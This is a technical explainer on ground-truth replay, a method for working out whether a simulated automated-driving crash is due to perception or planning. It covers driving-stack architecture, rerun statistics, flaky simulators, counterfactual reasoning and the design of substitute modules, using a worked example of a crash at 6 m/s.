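# Attributing simulated driving failures to perception or planning by ground-truth replay

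## The failure to be explained and what ground-truth replay does

Ground-truth replay is a way to find which part of an automated vehicle's software contributed to a failure in simulation. An engineer takes a simulated drive that ended in a crash, replaces one part of the software with correct information from the simulator, and runs the drive again to see whether the crash still happens.

Ground-truth replay is suited to simulation because it requires an exact record of the scene. A simulator has this record because it sets the position of every car and pedestrian, which driving software has to estimate from camera images and laser returns. Outside simulation, the record is hard to obtain. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around an indoor track and needed four motion-capture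 cameras, plus reflective markers on the car and the obstacles, to know where everything was.

### The driving stack

The driving stack is the chain of software modules that turns sensor data into steering and braking. Perception comes first. It takes camera images and lidar points (distances measured by laser) and produces an object list, which gives the position, size, class, velocity and identity of each object at one moment. Detection finds objects in a single frame, and tracking links detections across frames so that the car ahead keeps the same identity from one frame to the next. The *reference implementation* of Autoware, a widely used open-source stack, also includes an interpolator, which uses the tracker's output to keep an object on the list when the detector suddenly stops reporting it.

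Prediction then forecasts a likely path for each object. Planning combines those paths with a map and the vehicle's position, which a localization module estimates, and outputs a trajectory, which is a series of points, each with a position, speed and acceleration. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which studies failures module by module, divides the system in nearly the same way, though Autoware counts prediction as part of perception.

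Perception sends planning more than the object list. Autoware's *Planning*, which documents the messages between the two, also lists obstacle points without shape or velocity, a grid that marks obstacles and blind spots, and the colours of traffic signals. An engineer who corrects only the object list therefore leaves these other inputs uncorrected.

The modules run at different rates. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives the following values, which the developers observed in a 2023 tutorial run and do not treat as requirements.

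| From | Message | To | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detected objects | Tracking | 10 Hz |
| Prediction | Objects with predicted paths | Planning | 10 Hz |
| Localization | Position and motion of the vehicle | Planning | 50 Hz |
| Planning | Trajectory | Control | 10 Hz |
| Control | Driving command | Vehicle interface | 33 Hz |

Modules in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, usually run at 10 Hz or more, and some run at 100 Hz, according to *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024). At 10 Hz, a car moving at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m between messages.

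Braking changes where the car is a moment later, which changes the next camera image. The system is therefore a closed loop, meaning that its output changes its later input. If the planner brakes late, the car gets closer to the obstacle, and perception then works on a larger image of it. If the planner steers aside, the obstacle may leave the field of view. A perception error at one moment can thus alter every later message in the stack, including messages from modules that work correctly.

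An error can also have no effect on the outcome. For example, a detector may miss a distant car and find it again while the vehicle still has plenty of room to respond. Wang and colleagues measured how often module errors led to a failure of the whole vehicle. For every module they list, the average was below one half, even for the largest errors they counted. Finding an error in a recording is therefore weak evidence of what caused the crash.

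### Searching for failures

Failures like these are rare in ordinary driving, so developers search for them. A falsifier is a program that varies a simulated scenario (the speeds and positions of other cars, the weather) until the vehicle violates a stated requirement. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) formally defines the task as finding, for a given system model and requirement, a starting state and a sequence of inputs for which the simulated run breaks the requirement. Its example is emergency braking, where the car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle ahead. Dreossi and his colleagues already ran the search with an imaginary perfect image classifier.

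The hazard predicate is the formal condition under which a run counts as failed. For collisions it rests on the smallest distance that occurs anywhere in the run:

$$d_{\min} = \min_{t}\ \min_{O}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(B_{\text{ego}}(t),\, B_{O}(t)\big)$$

Here *B*<sub>ego</sub>(*t*) is the box around the automated vehicle at time *t*, *B<sub>O</sub>*(*t*) is the box around another object *O*, and dist is the shortest distance between the two boxes. A run is a crash if *d*<sub>min</sub> reaches zero. Under a stricter predicate, a run fails if *d*<sub>min</sub> falls below a margin *c*, which is how Wan and colleagues define a violation of safe distance. Other predicates cover speeding or failure to reach the destination.

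The distance is more useful to a falsifier than a yes or no. A run that misses the obstacle by 2 m is closer to failure than one that misses it by 20 m, so the falsifier can try further variations of the near miss. Dreossi and colleagues call this kind of score robustness, which is positive while the run satisfies the requirement and negative once it violates it. They also note that models this complex cannot be expected to be proved correct. The vehicle may still be unsafe if a falsifier finds no failures, and some of the failures it does find may be artifacts of how the simulator renders the scene.

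### Why the crash does not identify its cause

The hazard predicate gives one verdict on a whole run. During that run the stack produces more than a hundred messages a second, and Wan and colleagues note that a single planning message can hold over a thousand numbers. In a test of one or two minutes, each module executes at least 600 to 1,200 times. The verdict doesn't identify which execution, or even which module, caused the failure. A car that runs into the vehicle in front may have failed to detect it, failed to predict that it would brake, planned to stop too late, or applied the brakes too late.

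This is a practical problem for companies because different sub-teams usually build the different modules, and whoever reads the failure report has to send it to one of them. A wrong verdict wastes that team's time. Worse, engineers may retrain a detector that was good enough while the planner keeps the weakness that will cause the next crash. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless haulage trucks. A problem that appears in the driving software there may come from upstream sensors, delays between modules or a bad configuration value. The person who reports it sometimes adds a theory of the cause, which can draw on real operating experience but can also mislead the investigation.

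General expectations about which module tends to fail are not much help either. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that failures frequently concentrate in planning. But Wang and colleagues ran two search tools on the same driving stack for six hours each, and among the failures in which exactly one module made errors, that module was most often planning for AVFuzzer (23 of 51) and prediction for BehAVExplor (57 of 75). A further 47 failures from AVFuzzer and 190 from BehAVExplor could not be assigned to a single module. One harmless error elsewhere in the stack is enough to rule out such an assignment, so these counts show how seldom a failure can be traced to one module from a recording, not how often two modules cause a crash together.

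### Changing one thing and running it again

Ground-truth replay deals with this by applying what lawyers call the but-for test, which is whether the failure would have been absent if one factor had been different and all else equal. Wan and colleagues built a cause-analysis tool on this principle, which they state as "If X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred". *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets two related goals for analyzing a failed run, which are to reproduce the failure and to avoid it with a minimal change.

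Applying the test to software takes some care, because an engineer cannot simply delete the suspect messages. The planner needs an object list to run at all, and without one it fails for a new reason. The engineer therefore needs a ground-truth substitute, a stand-in that sends what the module should have sent, taken from the simulator's record. The procedure is then short:

1. Keep the scenario and the rest of the software as they were.
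2. Connect the substitute in place of the suspect module.
3. Run the scenario again from the start, with the vehicle free to move differently from the first run.
4. Evaluate the same hazard predicate on the new run.

The third step makes the rerun closed-loop. With a correct object list, the planner may brake earlier, which changes the car's position from then on and so changes the inputs to all the other modules. "All else equal" can therefore refer only to the scenario and the code, because most of the messages will differ.

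The other road users complicate this. In the scenarios of Wan and colleagues they follow fixed waypoints, and in *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, they repeat trajectories recorded on real roads. Scripted traffic makes runs easier to compare, but a scripted car does not react when the vehicle in front of it brakes earlier than in the original run. It may hit that vehicle from behind, and the rerun ends in a crash unrelated to the original one. It therefore helps to record the type of failure as well as whether one occurred, as the testing model in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations* does.

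Open-loop replay is an alternative that takes fewer resources. The engineer feeds recorded messages to a module and inspects its output, but that output changes nothing that follows. This works well for narrow questions, such as whether the tracker drops an object when it receives a particular series of frames, but it cannot show whether the car would have stopped. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, attributes part of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests to the fact that open-loop tests score the software in situations an expert driver got into, whereas closed-loop tests score it in situations it brought about itself. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*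 (2026) proposes, only as a candidate explanation, a "snowball effect" in which deviations too small to matter over four seconds grow into failures on a route of several minutes.

The investigation of a real crash included something close to both methods. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history, and it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second after doing so.

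Investigators built this timeline partly by playing back the recorded data. Playback doesn't change the drive, so it can show what the software output at each moment but not whether a stable classification would have led the car to stop in time. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system, which was inactive while Uber's software drove, would have handled 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation replaced Uber's entire driving system, so it cannot separate the effects of Uber's perception from those of its planning. Attributing the failure to perception or planning is also different from determining the cause of the accident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was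 looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

### A crash at 6 m/s

The running example is a much simpler crash. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that is 60 m ahead at time *t* = 0, when the tracker first reports it. To avoid braking for every false detection, the planner waits until the track is 1.0 s old, then brakes at a constant 3 m/s². (Uber similarly cited a concern about false alarms to explain its one second without braking.) For simplicity, the brakes act without delay.

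At 0.8 s the tracker loses the stopped vehicle. At 0.9 s it reports the vehicle again, but as a new object, and the age of the track restarts from zero. The car begins to brake only when the track reaches an age of 1.0 s, at *t* = 1.9 s.

| Time | Event | Speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First track starts | 15 m/s | 60 m |
| 0.8 s | Tracker loses the track | 15 m/s | 48 m |
| 0.9 s | New track starts | 15 m/s | 46.5 m |
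| 1.9 s | Braking starts | 15 m/s | 31.5 m |
| 4.9 s | Impact | 6 m/s | 0 m |

By 1.9 s the car has covered 15 × 1.9 = 28.5 m, which leaves 60 − 28.5 = 31.5 m. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m, which is 6 m more than it has. The speed at impact follows from the same relation, *v*² = 15² − 2 × 3 × 31.5 = 225 − 189 = 36, so *v* = 6 m/s. The minimum distance is zero, so the hazard predicate holds and the falsifier reports a failure.

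The planning and perception teams can each blame the other, and both have their calculations right. The planning team can argue that the car had to start braking by *t* = 1.5 s, with 37.5 m of road left, to stop in time, and that with an unbroken track it would have started at 1.0 s. The perception team can argue that the object was missing for only a tenth of a second in almost five, and that a planner should tolerate such a gap. The car would have stopped in time if it had braked at about 3.6 m/s² from the same 31.5 m, or if the planner had not discarded 0.8 s of evidence because an identity number had changed.

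## Checking that the failure repeats before changing anything

Before replacing a module, the engineer should run the failed scenario again with nothing changed. In the crash at 6 m/s, the tracker lost the stopped vehicle at 0.8 s. Suppose the tracker loses the vehicle in only one run out of five, depending on which camera frame reaches the detector at that moment. In the other four runs, the car stops in time. If the engineer now substitutes perfect tracking and the car stops, that is only weak evidence that the tracker was at fault, because the car would have stopped four times out of five without the substitute.

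Smaller variations may not matter. If a message arrives one cycle early or late, the car starts braking at 1.8 s or 2.0 s instead of 1.9 s and hits the obstacle at 5.2 m/s or 6.7 m/s. The verdict is still a collision. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) calls this hard flakiness, and uses soft flakiness for a change in the measured value, such as the minimum distance. Hard flakiness is the greater danger for ground-truth replay because the method compares verdicts.

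### How often simulated crashes repeat

In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Apollo ten times on each of 6,158 scenarios from eight scenario generators. The first run ended in a collision in 658 scenarios. Each rerun reproduced between 564 and 598 of these collisions; 471 occurred in every rerun, and the other 187 did not recur at least once. An engineer who reran one of the 658 scenarios at random, unchanged, would therefore have had a 9% to 14% chance of seeing no crash.

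In one scenario, a parked vehicle blocks the automated car near another vehicle that is waiting at a red light. The automated car sometimes pulls up beside the waiting vehicle, then hits it while turning left from a lane meant for going straight. In 16 of 20 runs, the automated car instead stopped well behind the waiting vehicle.

How often the verdict changes depends heavily on the simulator and the driving software. Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of the two, running each random test ten times. For the four combinations that included other traffic, the table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

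| Simulator | Driving software | Lane keeping | Distance to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in controller | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| CARLA | Pylot, a modular stack | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single network | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG | Built-in AI | 66.9% | 74.4% |

These are shares of all tests, including the many that never fail, so they are not comparable with the 187 out of 658 above.

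Whether a failure repeats also depends on the simulator. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of violations varied between runs in 40 of them. It did not vary in any of their 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, although the driving software was also different. In the most variable CARLA scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but the collision sensor reported zero to five collisions. An engineer can avoid that problem by computing the hazard predicate from recorded positions.

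Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding 1% to 5% of its test cases for this reason. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead looks for failures on which several simulators agree. Both approaches give a cleaner set of failures, but discarding an intermittent crash may hide a real weakness. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found something physically impossible in only one.

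### Where the variation comes from

Huai and colleagues traced the variation in their runs to message timing. Developers of Apollo and Autoware confirmed that both planners are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, but the input varies between runs. When a new prediction arrives, Apollo's planner plans from the latest message it has received from each of the other modules, a set that Huai and colleagues call a frame. If a position message arrives a few milliseconds later than in the previous run, the planner uses an older position. The car then moves slightly differently, which changes the next frame.

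On average, a rerun exactly reproduced 1,116 of 231,463 planned trajectories, about 0.5%. Most reruns still ended in the same crash, so a failure can repeat reliably even when almost none of the planned trajectories repeat exactly.

Simulators add variation of their own. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) tested CARLA without a driving stack, using cars and pedestrians that followed fixed waypoints. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, while three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a set of 100 reruns would include no such deviation 74% of the time (0.997<sup>100</sup>). In the main experiments, the deviation from the average path reached 59 cm.

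The deviation stayed below 1 cm up to any collision, as long as the load on the processor and graphics card was 75% or less. Ignoring what happens after a collision doesn't matter here, because the hazard predicate already holds at first contact. The load is a bigger problem, because replacing a neural network with ground truth may free up the graphics card and change the timing of other modules. Pass-through runs, covered in the next section, help check the effect of the substitution interface itself.

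### Replaying the planner's decision

Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, makes an intermittent failure repeatable by rerunning only the planner. It records the messages that pass between modules and later works out which ones the planner used. To do this, DeFT assumes that the planner collected the inputs for each frame between the arrival of the triggering message and the publication of the trajectory, that it probably used recent messages, and that it never used a message older than one in the previous frame. Recording the inputs inside the planner would be simpler, but it added about 50 ms to a typical response time of 220 ms when the team tried it.

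DeFT then runs the planner on these frames in order, which also restores internal state such as the age of a track. It reproduced 224,888 of the 231,463 trajectories exactly. For each crash, Huai and colleagues identified a faulty trajectory, meaning one that includes a point where the collision would occur if the car arrived at the planned time. DeFT reproduced the faulty trajectory for all 658 crashes, including the 187 intermittent ones.

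This is open-loop replay, so it shows what the planner decided but not what would have happened if it had decided differently. An engineer can correct the object list in a frame and see what the planner would have output, but the next frame still comes from the original drive. A faulty trajectory also doesn't prove that the planner was at fault. If perception never reported an obstacle, the planner could produce a trajectory straight through it, and that trajectory would also count as faulty.

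### How many reruns are enough

The engineer has to rerun the whole scenario to learn about the consequences, and has to do so many times if the failure is intermittent. If a scenario fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows how many clean runs bring this chance below 5%, a common threshold.

| Failure rate without the substitute | Chance that one rerun is clean | Clean runs needed |
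|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |

The calculation assumes that the engineer knows the failure rate exactly, but in practice the engineer estimates it from a limited number of unchanged runs. Four failures in 20 runs give an estimate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. The original crash should not count towards the estimate, because the falsifier selected that run for having failed.

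Fisher's exact test takes the uncertainty in both sets of runs into account. Suppose the scenario fails in 4 of 20 unchanged runs and in none of 20 runs with the substitute. If the substitute had no effect, the four failures could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all four fell in the unchanged set is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{4}}{\binom{40}{4}} = \frac{4845}{91390} \approx 0.053$$

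This *p*-value is one-sided because the question is whether the substitute reduces failures. It is just above the 5% threshold, even though 20 clean runs are more than the 14 in the table. With 30 runs of each kind and the same failure rates (6 failures against none), *p* falls to 0.012.

The engineer should choose the number of runs in advance. One more clean run with the substitute would lower the first result's p-value to 0.048, but adding runs until the p-value falls below the threshold makes a false positive more likely. Testing several modules also increases this risk. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

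If a substitute only halves the failure rate, its effect is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, an engineer needs roughly 160 runs with the substitute and 160 without. Amini and colleagues' runs with Pylot took 5.6 minutes on average, so this comparison would take about 30 hours on one machine, compared with less than four hours for the 40 runs above.

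Shortening the scenario may reduce the number of runs needed. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, remove parts of a failing test to find a smaller one that still fails. Here too, a clean run may mean either that they removed a necessary condition or that the failure happened not to occur that time. They therefore repeat runs, group the failures by type and compare the groups statistically. In their experiments with an elevator dispatcher and a small mobile robot, the shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals. If shortening a driving scenario raised its failure rate to 50%, ten runs of each kind could be enough (5 failures against none gives *p* = 0.016).

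### Holding the noise fixed

Engineers can also reduce the variation. A simulator's random choices, such as how pedestrians move, come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Chance and colleagues recommend fixing the seed and using CARLA's synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software after each step.

The original run and the substituted run can have different noise even if they share a seed. If the real detector draws random numbers and the substitute doesn't, every later draw shifts, and a number that previously determined a pedestrian's speed may now determine something else. Giving each source of randomness its own generator prevents this.

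Seeds also have no effect on what Osikowicz and colleagues call unintentional nondeterminism, such as variation in the order in which a computer runs parallel tasks. Synchronous mode removes some of it, but modules inside the driving stack may still exchange messages in a different order from run to run. Synchronous mode may also remove the failure if the crash depended on a late message, so the unchanged and substituted runs should use the same mode.

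With seeds under control, the engineer can pair the runs, running each seed once without the substitute and once with it. Only pairs with different verdicts give evidence about the substitute's effect. If it had no effect, a change from crash to clean would be as likely as the reverse, so four changes to clean and none to crash would have a probability of (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.063. This is no stronger as evidence than the unpaired result, but pairing also shows which crashes disappeared and whether new ones appeared. If the seed fully determines the run, a single pair shows what the substitute does under that seed.

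### One crash or a failure rate

The but-for question concerns one particular crash, so comparing failure rates doesn't quite answer it. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses medical treatment to explain the difference. An interventional comparison estimates how often patients would survive under another treatment, while a counterfactual comparison tries to determine whether a particular patient who died would have survived under it.

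Suppose a scenario fails in 20% of runs both with and without the substitute. The same noise might cause a crash either way, so that the substitute never matters, or the substitute might prevent every original crash and cause new ones in a different 20% of runs. These two cases have the same failure rates but give opposite answers to the but-for question. Oberst and Sontag show that this ambiguity remains even when the probabilities are fully known, so more runs with fresh noise cannot remove it.

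Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, divides a counterfactual calculation into three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the noise in the run that actually happened.
2. **Action:** change the one factor in question.
3. **Prediction:** work out the result with the same noise.

A simulator can store its random seeds and the driving stack can log its message times, so an engineer doesn't have to estimate the "noise" as a doctor would with a patient. If the engineer can reproduce both, ground-truth replay becomes a true counterfactual. Message timing is harder to reproduce than the seeds because the two drives diverge after the change and their messages no longer match one to one.

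Without the original noise, failure rates still put a limit on the answer. If the rate is *p*<sub>0</sub> without the substitute and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it, the share of original crashes that the substitute would have prevented is at least

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0}$$

when *p*<sub>1</sub> is the lower rate. A fall from 20% to 5% means that it would have prevented at least 75% of them. The share is exactly 75% if the substitute never turns a clean run into a crash, an assumption called monotonicity. A car that brakes earlier and gets hit from behind violates it.

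If the crash rate with the substitute is zero, the substitute would have prevented every original crash, and the distinction no longer matters. But from 20 crash-free runs, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. If the original rate was exactly 20%, that bound means the substitute would have prevented at least about 30% of the crashes. Sixty crash-free runs would raise that minimum to about 75%.

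## Choosing what the ground-truth substitute supplies

Once the engineer knows how often a crash repeats, they can build the ground-truth substitute. A simulator can supply many correct object lists, and the choice among them can change whether the crash is attributed to perception or planning.

In the crash at 6 m/s, the tracker first reports the stopped vehicle at 60 m, loses it after 0.8 s and then reports it as a new object. Suppose a substitute reports the vehicle from 70 m but leaves the break in tracking unchanged. The car again starts to brake 1.9 s after the first report, but it has 70 − 28.5 = 41.5 m left and needs 37.5 m, so it stops 4 m short of the vehicle. Any range above 66 m prevents the crash, even though the tracking fault remains. If a substitute both extends the range and repairs the tracking, the engineer cannot tell which change prevented the crash.

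The engineer therefore has to decide which objects the list includes and from what distance, how accurate their class, size, velocity and identity are, how often the planner receives a list, and how late each one arrives.

### Substitutes for Apollo and Pylot

Wan and colleagues built substitutes for four of Apollo's modules, using a driving simulator called LGSVL.

| Module | What the substitute does | What it assumes |
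|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sends the simulator's object list | Sensors can see every object in range |
| Prediction | Sends the path that the scenario file sets for each object | Prediction can know the future |
| Localization | Sends the vehicle's exact position | Positioning has no error |
| Control | Moves the vehicle directly along the planned trajectory | The vehicle can follow any plan |

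They built none for planning, because they know of no planner that always finds the best trajectory in the time available.

The simulator has a built-in substitute for perception. *Modular Testing*, a page of LGSVL's documentation, describes a virtual sensor that replaces Apollo's object detection and reports every vehicle and pedestrian within a set distance. Another virtual sensor replaces traffic-light detection. Together they let developers test planning as if perception made no errors. Attribution needs finer control than turning on both sensors at once. If a car runs a red light and hits crossing traffic, and then avoids the crash in a rerun with both sensors on, the engineer can't tell whether the correct light or the correct object list prevented it.

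The control substitute reads the next position from the planned trajectory and puts the vehicle there. If the plan requires braking at 9 m/s² on a wet road where the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s², the vehicle still brakes at 9 m/s² in the replay and avoids the crash. The failure is then wrongly attributed to control, when the plan was physically impossible to follow.

*Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) divides the stack more finely, with separate components for detection, tracking and prediction. It runs with the CARLA simulator and includes "perfect" versions of several components, which read their output from CARLA. Components that use the same message format are interchangeable, so an engineer can replace the detector with its perfect version and keep the real tracker.

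A substitute that runs faster than the original also causes fewer problems in Pylot than in Apollo. In Apollo, it can change which messages the planner combines. A Pylot component waits for a marker confirming that all the data for a given moment has arrived.

### Objects that no sensor could see

Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked truck and the car hits them. If the substituted list includes the pedestrian while they are still behind the truck, the planner can slow down early and avoid the crash. The but-for test then attributes the crash to perception, even though no camera or lidar on the car could have detected the pedestrian in time.

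Gog and colleagues used a similar scene to compare planners on ground-truth input. A truck in the opposite lane hides a person until they reach the automated car's lane, 20 m ahead of the car. At 16 m/s the car covers that distance in 1.25 s. Three of the six planner configurations avoided a collision at this speed, and those that planned faster generally did better. The slowest could take 0.76 s to plan, during which the car covers 12 of the 20 m. If the list had included the person while they were still behind the truck, even the slow configurations might have had time to stop, and the test would have shown little difference between the six.

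Research on training driving software has run into the same problem. A common method is to train a neural network to imitate an expert program that reads the simulator's exact state. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that such an expert reacts to road users that the network's sensors cannot see, and leaves small safety margins because it knows every speed and acceleration exactly. They rewrote an existing CARLA expert in several ways:

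- It ignores road users outside the camera view, allowing for their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It considers only traffic lights within the camera view.
- It drives no faster than nearby traffic, because the network does not always see speed-limit signs.
- It brakes for nearby hazards even without a predicted collision, and slows down at night or in heavy rain.
- It enlarges the boxes around oncoming vehicles when it turns across their path.

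They then trained the same network on equal amounts of data from each expert. Training on the rewritten expert's data raised the network's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short routes. The rewrite changed how the expert brakes as well as the information it uses, so the gain does not measure the effect of visibility alone.

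The rewritten expert itself scored 73 on the long routes, the same as the original. Restricting its knowledge did not lower its average score, which suggests that the outcome of most drives does not depend on hidden objects. An engineer cannot rely on that average when diagnosing a single crash, because a falsifier searches for unusual scenes, and in those the outcome may depend on a hidden pedestrian.

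Nguyen and colleagues' visibility rules are a reasonable starting point for a substitute. The engineer also has to decide when a partly hidden object counts as visible, for example by requiring a minimum number of lidar points on it. No threshold is obviously right, so it helps to run the scenario with both a strict and a lenient threshold. If the crash disappears only with the lenient threshold, the verdict depends on how well perception should recognize a partly hidden object.

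A visibility filter can also remove too much. If a cyclist passes behind a van for half a second, a good tracker keeps tracking the cyclist. A substitute that deletes the cyclist at once gives the planner less information than good perception would, and the planner may crash for a new reason. The substitute should keep an object for a short time after it disappears from view.

### Range, velocity and class

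TIER IV's scenario simulator for Autoware has a default detection range of 300 m. For ground-truth replay, the engineer should instead use the distance at which the car's own sensors can recognize each type of object. That distance may be much shorter for a pedestrian at night than for a truck in daylight.

Velocity is easy to overlook, because the simulator knows it from the first moment while a tracker has to estimate it from several positions. If each measured position has a standard error of σ and two measurements are Δ*t* apart, the velocity calculated from them has a standard error of

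$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

If position errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m and measurements are 0.1 s apart, a velocity estimated from two successive positions has a standard error of 2.8 m/s, which is too large to distinguish a stopped car from one moving at walking pace. Fitting a line through eleven positions over one second reduces the error to about 0.19 m/s, provided that the position errors are independent and the object keeps a constant speed. A substitute that sends the exact velocity in its first message therefore gives the planner accurate information up to a second earlier than a real tracker could. To avoid this, the engineer can send correct positions to the real tracker and let it estimate the velocity.

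A substitute with full bounding boxes can similarly give the planner an object's size before any sensor could measure it. The simulator's box covers the whole of a truck, for example, while a lidar behind the truck may receive returns only from its rear.

The simulator's object classes may not match the driving software's. The pedestrian in the Uber crash was pushing a bicycle, and an engineer rebuilding that scene would have to choose one class for her. Which class the engineer chooses might matter less than keeping it constant, because the software would have kept her tracking history even with a wrong class if that class had never changed. Running the scene once with the correct class and once with a constant wrong class would separate the effect of a wrong class from the effect of changes in class.

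### Predictions copied from the script

Wan and colleagues' prediction substitute takes each road user's path from the scenario file. If a pedestrian standing at the kerb will step into the road in two seconds, the planner receives that path in advance and can brake before the pedestrian moves. Preventing the crash this way doesn't show that the real prediction module made a mistake, because the pedestrian may have given no sign that they were about to step out.

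A fairer substitute uses only the past. For example, it might assume that each object will keep its true current velocity. Pylot includes a simple predictor that does this. If the crash disappears with the scripted path but not with the constant-velocity forecast, avoiding the crash required either knowledge of the future or a better model of how people behave. Small inaccuracies in the forecast should seldom matter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, about 1% of prediction errors of 0.1 m led to a failure of the whole vehicle, compared with 45% of errors of 1 m.

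The substitute can copy the script only if the other road users follow one. If they react to the automated vehicle, their future paths depend on what its planner does next, so the substitute has no true future path to send.

### Delay and update rate

Real perception takes time to process an image, but a simulator can send the object list almost immediately, which removes timing faults along with recognition faults. Suppose the tracker never loses the stopped vehicle, but an overloaded graphics card delays every list by 0.6 s. The car then starts to brake at 1.6 s with 36 m left, and hits the vehicle at 3 m/s. With an instant list the car stops in time, and the perception team may look for a recognition error that does not exist. If the substitute sends the same correct list 0.6 s late, the car crashes again, which shows that the delay alone was enough to cause the crash.

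Gog and colleagues measured how quickly correct information becomes outdated. They compared a perfect detector's output with the scene when the output would arrive, rather than when the camera took the image. They scored the detector by average precision, a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, and counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. In a simulated city drive at 20 m/s, a 35 ms delay halved the average precision of a perfect pedestrian detector. With a 20 ms delay, the median score was 1 at 10 m/s and 0 at 40 m/s.

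These scores probably overstate the danger. They depend on how far a pedestrian's outline shifts in the image, but the car moves only 0.7 m in 35 ms at 20 m/s. A planner that knows when the image was captured can also correct for the car's movement. Measuring how the delay affects a crash requires a closed-loop rerun that includes it.

Pylot has a mode that accounts for processing time. It advances CARLA in steps of less than 5 ms and holds back each driving command until the simulated time reaches the time of the sensor reading plus the software's processing time. An engineer can delay a ground-truth object list in the same way, by recording how long the real perception module took on each frame and holding the correct list for equally long. The list must describe the scene at the time of the image. If it contains the positions at the time of delivery, the substitute still supplies information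 that is too fresh, despite the delay.

It also helps to keep the real perception module running but discard its output, so the load on the graphics card stays about the same.

The update rate can also change whether a failure is attributed to perception or planning. A planner that confirms an obstacle after ten consecutive reports would need 1 s with a 10 Hz detector, but only 0.05 s if the simulator sends a ground-truth list at every step of a 200 Hz simulation.

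### Correcting one kind of error at a time

Replaying a crash with a full list of visible objects shows only whether some perception error was necessary for the crash. Partial substitutes, which correct one kind of error and leave the rest of the real perception output unchanged, can help identify which kind of error was necessary.

Suppose that in the crash at 6 m/s the detector reported the stopped vehicle correctly in every frame, but the tracker failed to recognize that the detections belonged to the same object. The table shows what each rerun would produce.

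| What the substitute corrects | If the crash disappears, it needed | Crash at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects only | A missed detection | Still happens |
| Positions only | A position error | Still happens |
| Classes only | A wrong or changing class | Still happens |
| Identities only (perfect tracking) | A tracking error | Car stops 7.5 m short |
| Everything, with the real delay | An error in the list's contents | Car stops 7.5 m short |
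| Everything, without delay | An error in contents or timing | Car stops with slightly more room |

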